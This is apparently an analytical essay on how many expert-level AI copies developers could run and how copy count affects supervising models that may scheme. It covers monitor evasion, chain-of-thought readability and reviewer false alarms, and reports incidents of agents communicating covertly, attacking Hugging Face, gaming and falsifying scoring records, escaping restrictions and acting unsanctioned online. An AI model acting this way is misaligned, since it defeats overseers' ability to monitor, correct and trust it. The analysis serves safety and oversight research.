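Suppose that inference scaling leaves a developer with 70,000 expert-equivalent workers instead of 7 million. If the cost of each worker falls tenfold in a year and spending doubles, the developer can run 20 times as many by the end of it. The time needed to make up a hundredfold shortage is

ln 100 ÷ ln(yearly fall in cost × yearly growth in spending) years.

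| Yearly fall in the cost of the same work | Spending stays flat | Spending doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 1.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 1.5 years |
| 5-fold | 2.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 3-fold (better algorithms alone) | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 1.7-fold (Zhu's index of prices per token) | 9.0 years | 3.8 years |
| No fall | Never | 6.6 years |

At the 5- to 10-fold rate, the shortage lasts between a year and a half and three years. The threefold row fits a developer that keeps the same chips and improves only its software, but developers have been adding chips quickly. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI's computing power grew more than fourfold in 2025. Growth at that rate, combined with a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, would end the shortage in about 1.8 years if the new chips were used to run experts rather than to train the next model.

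If costs stopped falling, the developer could add workers only by spending more. Suppose costs fall tenfold in the first year and then stop falling. With flat spending, the developer never gets beyond 700,000 workers. If spending doubles every year, the developer reaches 7 million workers after about 3.3 years, or 4.3 if costs fell only fivefold before they stopped falling.

Zhu found that prices were flat in early 2026, which shows that their fall can at least pause. A chip shortage could also raise the price of the strongest models, and Epoch AI expects everyday users would then switch to smaller, cheaper ones. But a developer that owned its chips would still benefit from better algorithms, whatever it charged its customers. Its costs would stop falling only if the algorithms stopped improving, for instance because expert-level work needs a model of at least a certain size and developers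 have already reached that minimum.

Commenters on *Counting AGIs* disputed whether the shortage would last even that long. One expected the first transformative system to need every available trick for using computation at inference, perhaps including millions of copies working as a swarm, none of which would be transformative on its own. He doubted that developers could replace those tricks with more training. The essay partly addresses this by adjusting for ability per token, which allows for a system that needs far more tokens than a person.

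Another commenter agreed that the very first expert-level systems might be few and costly, but thought this period would be too short to matter. They argued that a system using many times more computation than a brain would have obvious inefficiencies that it could find and remove itself in hours or days. Someone replied that such a system might amount to a single Einstein, who would speed up an AI company by a factor of perhaps 1.2, and that AI companies already employ brilliant researchers without their costs collapsing within days.

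The measured rates support the slower view. To remove a hundredfold inefficiency in a week, progress would have to be at least 100 times as fast as the 5- to 10-fold yearly trend. If AI doubled the pace, the shortage would still last between 1.0 and 1.4 years. However, the measured rates come from models that many people had already worked to make efficient, and savings might be easier to find in a hastily built first system. A few large savings in the first weeks are plausible, but a hundredfold saving in days would be far faster than anything in the price data.

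Expert-level AI should cost more than human labour for a much shorter time than it stays scarce. If ordinary AI work costs 3% of a person's wages, a hundredfold increase in computation raises that to three times the wages. With costs falling 5- to 10-fold a year, the system would be cheaper than a person in six to eight months, when there would still be far fewer AI workers than the hardware could otherwise support. Each AI worker would then bring in more than it cost, so the developer could borrow to rent more chips, and spending would be unlikely to stay flat.

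## How long human-expert-level systems remain the strongest

Falling costs and borrowed money can turn a few expert-level systems into a large workforce, but this takes time. If a much stronger system arrives first, the developer will want to use the chips for that system instead. Many expert-level copies will therefore exist before stronger systems do only if costs fall and access opens before the next large gain in ability.

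### Starting from 10,000 copies

Suppose that the first expert-level system needs so much computation that its developer can run only 10,000 copies, each doing the work of one professional. If that number grows by a factor of g every year and the critical window lasts W years, then by the end of the window the developer can run

10,000 × gᵂ copies.

At the recent yearly fall in cost, g is between 5 and 10 even if spending stays flat.

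| Critical window | Copies at 5-fold growth | Copies at 10-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 15,000 | 18,000 |
| One year | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Two years | 250,000 | 1 million |
| Five years | 31 million | 1 billion |

With a three-month window, the developer never has many more copies than it could afford on the first day. With a one-year window, the copies eventually outnumber the 2025 staff of all the leading AI developers by at least five to one. The five-year figure of a billion copies is not a serious forecast, because the cost trend and the demand for expert work are both unlikely to last that long. But even thirty copies could grow to between 94,000 and 3 million in five years.

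A developer that buys chips can reach the same growth rate with smaller savings from software. AI 2027 forecasts that the leading company's computing power will grow 3.4-fold a year, because the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.25-fold and the company's share of it grows 1.5-fold. With a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, the number of copies would grow about tenfold a year, provided that the company doesn't move chips from running experts to training their successor.

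### How fast stronger systems arrive

The length of task that leading models can complete has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If that continues, a system that can barely complete a one-month project will be followed within three months by one that can complete a seven-week project, and within a year by one that can complete an eight-month project. After five years the projects would be about 2,700 years long, so the measure must stop being meaningful before then.

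An AI's ability to complete longer tasks is also an imperfect sign that the window has closed. A good engineer can already work on one project for eight months, so an AI that can do the same isn't necessarily much stronger than an expert and may only be more reliable.

METR has pointed out problems with its own figures. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

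The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress on some abilities is still exponential, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Records of actual work show a slower trend than benchmarks do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that the length of task OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time inside the company grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than AI 2027's scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because the results have to be marked automatically. His evidence includes little or nothing from Anthropic, which has published less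 detailed data than OpenAI.

Progress may have sped up most at Anthropic. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) describes the warning line the company set itself as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up below that level. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the confidential version, where it gave a central estimate just under two, and that by METR's calculation one of the company's indicators pointed to 1.97.

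That August finding is now out of date and may have been wrong when Anthropic published it. METR judged it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR later estimated a 1.9-fold pace, which is close to that threshold.

Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year, but Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Even people who have seen the redacted evidence disagree about it, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)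 acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Staff who used the most capable one claimed twice the productivity gain that staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If a slightly better model arrives every month or two, no single one closes the critical window, but their combined improvement over a year could.

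### Whether the feedback sustains itself

If AI speeds up AI research, each new model could help produce the next one sooner, and the window could shrink to almost nothing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong this feedback would have to be. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI alone can keep speeding up progress, without any growth in human staff or computing power. In their model, this happens when

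return to research × research gained from more capable AI × capability gained from better algorithms > 1.

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last term at 6.5 from how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rise with training compute. The middle term must therefore be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index, which is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, has to make research at least 15% more productive.

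Almost no direct evidence exists for that middle term. Anthropic's engineers claimed that AI had made them four times as productive, after a rise of roughly 16 points since early 2025. That is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold claim is very likely too high, so the true figure is probably below 9% and well short of the threshold.

Their result is compatible with a doubling of Anthropic's pace. At 9% per point, any gain from better algorithms leads to a second gain about 56% as large as the original, then a third about 31% as large as the original, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 times the original gain. Feedback too weak to sustain itself could therefore still more than double the rate at which algorithms improve, but progress would then settle at the faster rate instead of accelerating indefinitely.

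The feedback is probably getting stronger. If the best internal model makes Anthropic's staff twice as productive as Mythos 5 did, the gain would meet the threshold of 15% per point as long as the newer model is no more than about 4.5 points better. But the productivity estimate rests on self-reports, to which METR gives very little weight. Recent changes could also have raised the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort now grows sixfold a year while algorithms still improve only threefold, the return to research falls to about 0.6 and the threshold rises to about 25% per point.

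Progress could also come in spurts. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls to 55% of what it was, and it can't fall below 50% until somebody improves the other process. A developer might therefore get one much stronger model quickly and then wait years for the next.

Cunningham and colleagues also think that progress may accelerate sooner in abilities that are easy to check. A system could then be far better at programming than the best programmers but no better at tax law than a good tax lawyer. The expert-level stage would end years earlier in programming and parts of AI research, the fields that produce the next model, than in some other professions.

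### What faster research does to the number of copies

Faster research shortens the window, but it can also bring forward the efficiency gains that let a developer run more expert-level systems. A developer might start with 10,000 copies and have a one-year window, during which its algorithms improve threefold and its computing power grows 3.4-fold. By the end of the year, it could run about 102,000 copies. If AI doubles the pace of research, the same algorithmic improvement and stronger successor arrive after six months. Computing power has grown only 1.8-fold by then, so the developer could run about 55,000 copies.

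Doubling the pace therefore halves the window and nearly halves the number of copies. The whole loss comes from having less time to install chips. This assumes that AI speeds up cuts in running costs as much as gains in ability, but METR's estimate covers only ability. If researchers use AI mainly to build stronger models rather than cheaper ones, far fewer expert-level copies will exist when the successor arrives.

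Faster research does not speed up a security review or a change in the law. A government that takes nine months to approve wider use would finish in time if human-expert-level systems remained the strongest for a year, but not if they were surpassed after six months.

### What could hold progress near human level

Technical progress might stall just as systems reach the level of human experts. A method might produce an AI that can do 90 or 95% of expert work but not the original science needed to improve on it. The developer could still buy chips and run more copies. If its computing power grew 3.4-fold a year and algorithms became no more efficient, 10,000 copies would become 34,000 after one year and about 4.5 million after five. Such a plateau is the clearest route to a world with many expert-level systems and nothing stronger.

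Second Thoughts predicts that the stage just above human level will last years, if not decades. It argues that AI will master the tasks of AI research one after another, slowed throughout by a shortage of hardware for experiments. Recent progress in coding suggests that decades is too long, but METR's results on judgment fit the paper's prediction that AI will master complex, novel tasks last.

A government might pause development because human-level AI alarms politicians more than weaker systems did. The effect on the number of copies would depend on what the pause covered. If companies could no longer train new models but could still run existing ones and make them more efficient, 10,000 copies would grow to 250,000 or more during a two-year pause. If the government also restricted chips or use, the number might hardly grow. A pause seems unlikely in the United States at present. When Amodei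 called for a voluntary slowdown in September, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, according to The Indian Express.

A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of new chips. The successor would take longer to train, but the developer would also have to run its experts on the hardware it already had. If better algorithms cut the compute each copy needs to a third every year, the developer would have 30,000 copies after one year and 90,000 after two. That is fewer than it would have after a plateau with more efficient software and plentiful chips. Smaller setbacks have similar effects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

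Developers might also voluntarily hold back from building stronger systems, but this extends the window only while every competitor able to build one does the same. If the nearest rival is three months behind and doesn't stop, the leader can extend the window by about three months, enough time for the number of copies to grow from 10,000 to 15,000 or 18,000.

The weakest reason to expect a long stage is that new models take a long time to prepare. Training runs have commonly lasted about 100 days, but a company can finish models more often than that by starting one run before another ends, or by continuing to train a model it already has. Anthropic, for example, completed three models in about four months.

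### Restricted releases and pauses

A developer that is restricted from running more copies of a system still gains capacity from more efficient software and new chips, whereas one limited by cost has no spare capacity. Suppose human-expert-level systems remain the strongest for one year, and a rule limits a developer to 10,000 copies for the first nine months. When the rule ends, the developer can immediately run between 33,000 and 56,000 copies, and by the end of the year it can run as many as if there had been no rule. If the rule lasts thirteen months, the developer never runs more than 10,000 copies while they are still the strongest.

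OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity models are a small example. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (2026) describes it as a version of the company's flagship GPT-6 Astra built to keep vulnerability research within an agreed scope. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved customers of its advanced security programme over the following weeks.

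On the same day, OpenAI opened the previous model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, to all customers in that programme, so access to the older system widened only once a stronger one was in use. If developers treat the first expert-level systems this way, they will become common only after they have stopped being the best. The comparison is limited because OpenAI restricted these models for one dangerous skill, and developers might not restrict a system that drafts contracts or designs bridges.

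A short customer list also gives little indication of how much work a model is doing. OpenAI's own researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated high severity, CNA reports, and the model helped develop working exploits for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities. OpenAI could have done this with a few copies or with thousands under the same customer restrictions.

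The pauses of 2026 were much shorter than any of the critical windows considered here. According to Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026), OpenAI released Astra in September, about a month after pausing it over safety concerns. It then stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had used teams of agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found.

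That pause lasted 11 days and also covered the company's internal use of its frontier models, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. At 5- to 10-fold yearly growth, 11 days adds only 5 to 7% more copies. A longer pause could matter a great deal, but its effect would depend on what it stopped. Stopping only the training of new models would keep expert-level systems the strongest for longer and leave time to add more copies of them, while stopping their use as well would extend that period without putting the copies to work.

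### What the forecasts say about numbers

The number of expert-level copies depends on the time between the first expert-level system and the first much stronger one, but forecasters often give a date for only one milestone, and their milestones differ. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to build its own successor autonomously. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance deep learning and alignment. Neither forecast includes a number of copies. Clark's forecast is more useful for estimating when the period when expert-level systems are the strongest might end than when it begins, since an AI that can build its successor could soon be replaced by it.

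Cunningham and colleagues report that in an August 2025 survey, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, gave a median of 8%. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise roughly in step with the logarithm of effective compute, so METR's estimate for Anthropic corresponds to effective compute growing nearly twice as fast as before. The 8% forecast now looks too low, although METR's estimate reflects one company's progress on easily checked tasks, not the whole field's.

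The AI Futures Project's AI 2027 predicts a million copies of superintelligent systems, not expert-level ones, by the end of 2027. The estimate depends on forecasts of chips, efficiency and the share of computing power used for running AIs, as well as the date superintelligence arrives. If superintelligence arrived on schedule without the efficiency gains, there would be far fewer copies.

People now disagree about whether that scenario is running early or late. Zvi infers from METR's estimate of a doubled pace that progress is several months ahead of it, while Naam finds that performance on real work at OpenAI is falling further behind it. Both could be right, because METR measured the growth of benchmark scores and Naam looked at how long a task models can complete reliably at work. If the benchmarks are the better guide, expert-level systems are more likely to remain the strongest for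 months than for years, and something stronger would probably replace 10,000 initial copies before they grew to 100,000. If Naam's evidence is better, expert-level systems will arrive later but may remain the strongest for long enough to number in the hundreds of thousands or more.

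## How the number of copies changes supervision of AIs that may scheme

A developer whose workforce of expert-level AIs grows from 10,000 copies to 100,000 in a year has ten times as much AI work to supervise. If the developer can't rule out that the model is scheming, it has to plan as though any copy might do harm when it gets the chance. Supervision is harder when there are more copies, but also when each copy is more capable, and thirty very capable copies may be harder to supervise than 30,000 at the level of an ordinary human expert.

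The difficulty of supervising the copies depends mainly on how many actions someone has to review, how much harm one copy can do, how likely the copies are to share a motive, and how much the developer learns when it catches one scheming. The amount of useful work the copies do matters too, because a developer could avoid the risk by running no AIs.

| | Actions to review | Harm one copy can do | Likelihood of a shared motive | What one detection reveals | Useful work gained |
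|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Many, expert level** | Millions a day | About as much as a corrupt professional | High | A possible fault in every copy, which the developer can test for quickly | The output of a large workforce |
| **Many, well beyond experts** | Millions a day, many hard to understand | Possibly catastrophic | High | The same, if reviewers recognise the problem | More than any human workforce could produce |
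| **Few, expert level** | Thousands a day | About as much as a corrupt professional | High | The same, but with fewer copies to test | The output of one department |
| **Few, well beyond experts** | Thousands a day, many hard to understand | Possibly catastrophic | High | The same, but with few copies to test and results that are hard to interpret | A handful of discoveries nobody else could make |

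In every row, the copies are likely to share a motive because they all have the same weights, whether there are 30 or 30,000. The number of copies mostly affects the workload and what the copies could do together.

### A fixed staff and a growing workload

Suppose each of 30 copies takes 200 consequential actions a day, such as making a payment or changing a company's software. Reviewing all 6,000 actions at five minutes each takes 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour days, and the developer has just enough staff to do it. With 30,000 copies, there are 6 million actions a day, and the same staff can review 0.1% of them. Reviewing them all would take more than 60,000 people.

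If the staff picks actions at random and recognises every harmful one it sees, the chance of catching at least one of k harmful attempts is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ,

where f is the share of actions reviewed. With thirty copies f is 1, so the staff catches the first attempt. With 30,000 copies f is 0.001, which gives about a 1% chance of catching at least one of 10 attempts and about a 63% chance with 1,000 attempts.

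Which of these figures matters more depends on whether attempts become more common as copies are added. If one action in 6,000 is harmful regardless of the number of copies, 30 copies make one attempt a day and 30,000 make 1,000. The staff reviews 6,000 actions either way, so it catches about one attempt a day, but with 30,000 copies it misses about 999.

A model might instead make only ten attempts a day, no matter how many copies are running. With 30,000 copies, the staff would need about ten weeks to have a 50% chance of catching an attempt, and by then they would have missed nearly 700.

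A developer can survive many missed attempts if each does little damage. If a company pays 999 false invoices of $50 each before it catches one and stops the system, it loses about $50,000. But if one success is enough to cause a disaster, a 63% chance of catching something among 1,000 attempts is almost worthless. Whether the same review is adequate or hopeless can therefore depend on how much harm each copy can do.

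Hiring more reviewers soon becomes uneconomic. At five minutes per action, each copy needs about two full-time reviewers, so if the copy does only one professional's work, checking it costs more than the work is worth. Limiting how many consequential actions each copy can take is cheaper. If the limit were one every five days, the 30,000 copies would together take 6,000 a day, the same as before. They could still analyse data and draft documents, but they would be much less useful for jobs that involve constantly spending money or changing live systems.

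### Where the calculation is too kind

If reviewers recognise only a share r of the harmful actions they see, f in the formula becomes f × r. With r at one half, the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 attempts by the larger workforce falls from 63% to 39%. At the same r, a staff that reviews everything thirty copies do would still almost certainly catch at least one of ten attempts, but would miss five on average.

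The calculation also assumes that attempts are spread evenly over time. A scheming AI would wait for a good opportunity, so months without a detection would be little evidence of what it would do when an opportunity came. The formula also treats each action as harmful or harmless by itself, but a reviewer can see some harm only by considering several actions together.

The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which matter much more once AI does some of the reviewing. Suppose an AI reviewer reads all 6 million actions and flags 80% of the harmful ones and 1 in 1,000 of the harmless ones. That produces about 6,000 false alarms a day, almost exactly as many as the staff can check. If there are ten harmful attempts, the staff now sees about eight of them and is almost certain to catch at least one, compared with a 1% chance under random review.

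This result depends heavily on the rate of false alarms. If the AI reviewer wrongly flags one harmless action in 100, it sends the staff about 60,000 false alarms a day. The staff can check only a tenth of the flagged actions, so the chance of catching at least one of ten attempts falls to 57%.

It also depends on the AI reviewer making independent mistakes. If the ten attempts are so similar that the reviewer catches either all or none, the chance of catching any is 80%. If the reviewer is a copy of the model under review and that model is scheming, the chance may be close to zero. A developer that gives this a 10% probability can't be more than 90% sure of catching an attempt, however accurate the reviewer is in tests.

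### What AI reviewers did in practice

The fullest public account of AI reviewers at work is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It covers an incident in July 2026, when about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents that had found an unauthorised way to communicate took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 agent records, many of them millions of tokens long. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 worth of computation.

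That is about $300 per record. Reviewing one such record a day from each copy would cost a developer about $9,000 a day for 30 copies and about $9 million a day for 30,000. Routine monitoring should be much cheaper, since the investigators went back over the same records with many different questions. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company monitors all the work GPT-6 Astra does with tools for outside customers, and that this takes significant computing power.

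The investigators thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI reviewers' mistakes. One reviewer missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. The reviewers also tended to accept the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. One described plainly malicious behaviour without making clear that it was malicious. When the investigators asked a second AI to check, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

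Wijk and colleagues still considered a similar investigation without AI completely infeasible in the time they had. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them about the rest. This doubt is more serious because they depended on AI to investigate. They noticed no specific lie, but weren't confident that they would have noticed one.

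The AI reviewers brought f close to 1, which human reviewers could not have done. Nobody knows what r was. A developer could estimate r by giving the reviewers records with known problems, but the estimate would apply to a scheming reviewer only if the reviewer behaved the same way when the problems were real.

### What one copy reveals about the others

A company with 30,000 human employees, each with an independent 1% chance of being a saboteur, should expect about 300 saboteurs. It can plan for that many and rely on the other 29,700 to report them. If the company instead has 30,000 copies of one model, and a 1% chance that the model is scheming, the average is still 300 saboteurs. But there is a 99% chance that there are none and a 1% chance that all 30,000 copies have the same motive to sabotage, in which case security that relies on an honest majority fails completely.

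The advantage of supervising copies is that catching one reveals much more than catching one employee. If a company finds that an accountant has been selling its secrets, it has learned little about its other accountants. A confirmed case of scheming in one copy is strong evidence about all the others, because training probably produced the motive and every copy has the same weights.

Most evidence will be weaker than a confirmed case. Suppose that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is scheming. A copy then misbehaves in a way that a scheming model would in half of such tests and a harmless but careless one in 5%. The probability of scheming rises to

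(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 53%.

If a second copy does the same in an independent test, the probability rises to about 92%. With many copies, the developer could run hundreds of such tests in an afternoon. But a scheming model would probably misbehave in far fewer than 50% of tests, so passing many of them would be only weak evidence that it isn't scheming.

Acting on the evidence also disrupts more work when there are many copies. A company can dismiss one dishonest accountant and keep the rest, but a developer that stops trusting a model has to restrict every copy. The developer would lose the work of a department if it had thirty copies, but might lose most of its workforce in one day if it had 30,000. A loss that large gives it a strong reason to hope that an ambiguous case was a mistake.

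Copies with identical weights can behave differently. In July 2026, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, so about a fifth of that model's runs went wrong. Some of the difference between runs may come from circumstances, since faulty instructions led some agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within its intended limits.

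The Hugging Face incident suggests that contact between copies greatly affects how they behave. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few percent of the total. But of the 533 agents that were in contact with others before the attack and still active during it, over 90% quickly joined in. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Supervisors who observe one copy alone could badly underestimate what the same model would do in a group.

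The agents sometimes coordinated badly and came into conflict, but Wijk and colleagues believe that together they reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Adding up what individual copies can do may therefore underestimate the harm that many expert-level systems could cause.

Using several different models would reduce the chance that all the copies share a motive. But different models might still cooperate, as GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased model did despite having different weights. Both came from OpenAI, so the incident is weaker evidence that models from rival companies would cooperate.

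### Why neither incident establishes scheming

The agents in the Hugging Face attack seem to have wanted a good score on their test. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, told Fortune (2026) in July that the incident showed no sign of scheming. The investigators later discovered that some agents had tried to falsify records of their own work, but found that this too was meant to trick the scorer.

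The agents in the UK tests deceived people while trying to complete the task the testers had set. AISI also couldn't establish when the agents understood that their actions were real, or to what extent they believed they were in a fictional scenario. Neither case shows an AI that behaved well under testing in order to gain power later. In both cases, the agents misbehaved during a test, when a schemer would have had the most reason to behave well.

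For the same reason, the review formula cannot use either 700 in 1,200 or 10 in 122 as the rate at which a scheming model would attempt harm. A score-seeking model may misbehave often and give its developer plenty of warnings, while a scheming one may give none until an attempt is likely to succeed. The incidents are better evidence about supervision, and the UK one shows that having few copies makes close review possible but does not ensure that anyone does it. The UK team had only 122 runs, few enough for people to review in full. Yet the behaviour began on 25 July, and the team discovered it only on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected unusual traffic.

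### Readable reasoning

Reviewers would recognise more harmful actions if they could see why an AI took them. Many models reason in ordinary language before they act, and a person or another AI can read this chain of thought. Finnveden argues in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* that such readable reasoning would make a large group of weaker systems easier to oversee than a stronger system that does the same amount of useful work.

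A group of weaker systems would reach an expert-level result through many small steps. A human supervisor could have made nearly all of these steps, so the supervisor could follow the work and notice if it turned towards something dangerous. A system far beyond human experts might reach the same result in one leap that nobody could follow.

People couldn't read most of this text, though. At 100 tokens per second, one copy running around the clock writes 8.6 million tokens a day. A person reading 300 words a minute gets through about 190,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so each copy would need about 46 readers. The staff can check every action of thirty copies, but reading all of those copies' reasoning would take more than 1,300 people. AI reviewers would have to read nearly all of it, and readable reasoning would help mainly by letting people check what those reviewers flagged.

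Finnveden himself had doubts, because developers might train a whole group of AIs on whether its final result was good, regardless of how the members communicated. The members might then exchange strings of numbers that mean nothing to people, or write English with a hidden second meaning. On subjects where AI is much better than people, a supervisor might not understand the AIs' reasoning even before such training.

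He hoped that training large groups this way would be too expensive to do much of, and that even a distorted form of English would be easier to interpret than the inside of a neural network. He also suggested that people could judge an AI's proposals by examining the reasons for them, without rewarding the AI for the results of carrying them out. This should work best for groups of weaker systems, whose good ideas ought to break down into steps that people can understand. But he acknowledged that this approach would be a serious handicap in practice, since a developer that applied it strictly might have to judge new code without running it. It would also reward proposals for looking good to people, whether or not they are good.

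Finnveden's hope about cost has held up worst. Reinforcement learning on long tasks is now standard, and one researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate with each other in certain cases. When a reviewer of his essay raised inference scaling, Finnveden replied that the safety benefits would probably remain, because a model that reaches a good recommendation by thinking at length in English should be able to give an argument that people can follow.

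In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, then its newest model, was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. It sometimes got past monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI asked for evasion, so they are better evidence of the model's ability to evade monitors than of its tendency to do so.

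OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but if the monitor relied on the model's written reasoning, flags could have fallen partly because misbehaviour had become harder to see.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and concludes that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That would support Finnveden's argument, because an AI would still have to write out its reasoning on hard tasks. However, The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's technical documentation as saying that monitorability was significantly lower at most output lengths. If so, longer reasoning doesn't restore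 monitorability.

Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly, so the model can do more computation before writing each word. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about other developers copying the design and extending it until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

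An AI's work is easier to read when the model does more of it in writing, and this has no fixed connection with the number of copies. A few systems that reach expert level only by thinking at enormous length would have the advantage that Finnveden expects from many weaker ones. They might lose that advantage as they became cheaper. If a developer trains a new model to give the same answers without the long reasoning, the developer can run far more copies, but each copy leaves less for a reviewer to read. Moving from few expert-level systems to many could then increase the number of actions and make each one harder to check.

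### What a developer gains and loses with few copies

In his essay for Forethought, Ord sees an advantage in a period when the first human-level systems cost more to run than human workers, because researchers could study the systems for safety work, or show them to world leaders, before they had transformed society. With only 30 copies, staff can also spend a week reviewing a suspicious action without falling far behind on the rest, which they couldn't do with 30,000.

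Stolen weights would be worth less too, since the thief would still have to pay the high cost of running the model. That cost would also limit how many copies could run unsupervised, because a thief with the hardware of a small company might run only one or two. But Ord notes that running a model, unlike training it, can easily be spread over many sites. A government that tracks AI by watching the largest data centres might miss some of this computing.

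With fewer copies, a developer mainly loses observations. If it tests thirty copies once each and none misbehaves, it can be 95% confident only that the rate of misbehaviour in that test is below about 10%. The same result with 30,000 copies would lower that bound to about 0.01%. A fault that appears once in 1,000 runs would show up about thirty times in the larger group and probably not at all in the smaller one.

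Testing for longer can make up for some of this. Thirty copies tested once a day for 100 days give 3,000 observations, enough to bring the limit down to about 0.1%. But the tests might be expensive. At $3,000 each, about what o3 cost per puzzle, they would cost $9 million in total. A developer would also have to divide its scarce copies between testing and useful work, and a stronger model might replace the system before the testing was finished.

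Thirty expert-level copies would also do much less safety research than 30,000. For a developer worried mainly about harm from the system itself, few expert-level copies are the easiest of the four cases to supervise. But a developer that needs AI to do a lot of safety research before stronger systems arrive may have good reason to accept the harder job of supervising many.

When there are only a few copies but they are well beyond expert level, reviewers may not recognise a harmful action when they see it. If thirty copies take 6,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and reviewers recognise only one harmful action in 1,000, then reviewing everything gives a 1% chance of catching at least one of the ten. Perfect reviewers would have the same chance if they checked only 0.1% of the actions. Adding reviewers helps less than it does with many expert-level copies, where doubling the staff doubles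 the share of actions it reviews. Here the staff already reviews everything, and more people with the same knowledge would probably miss the same things.

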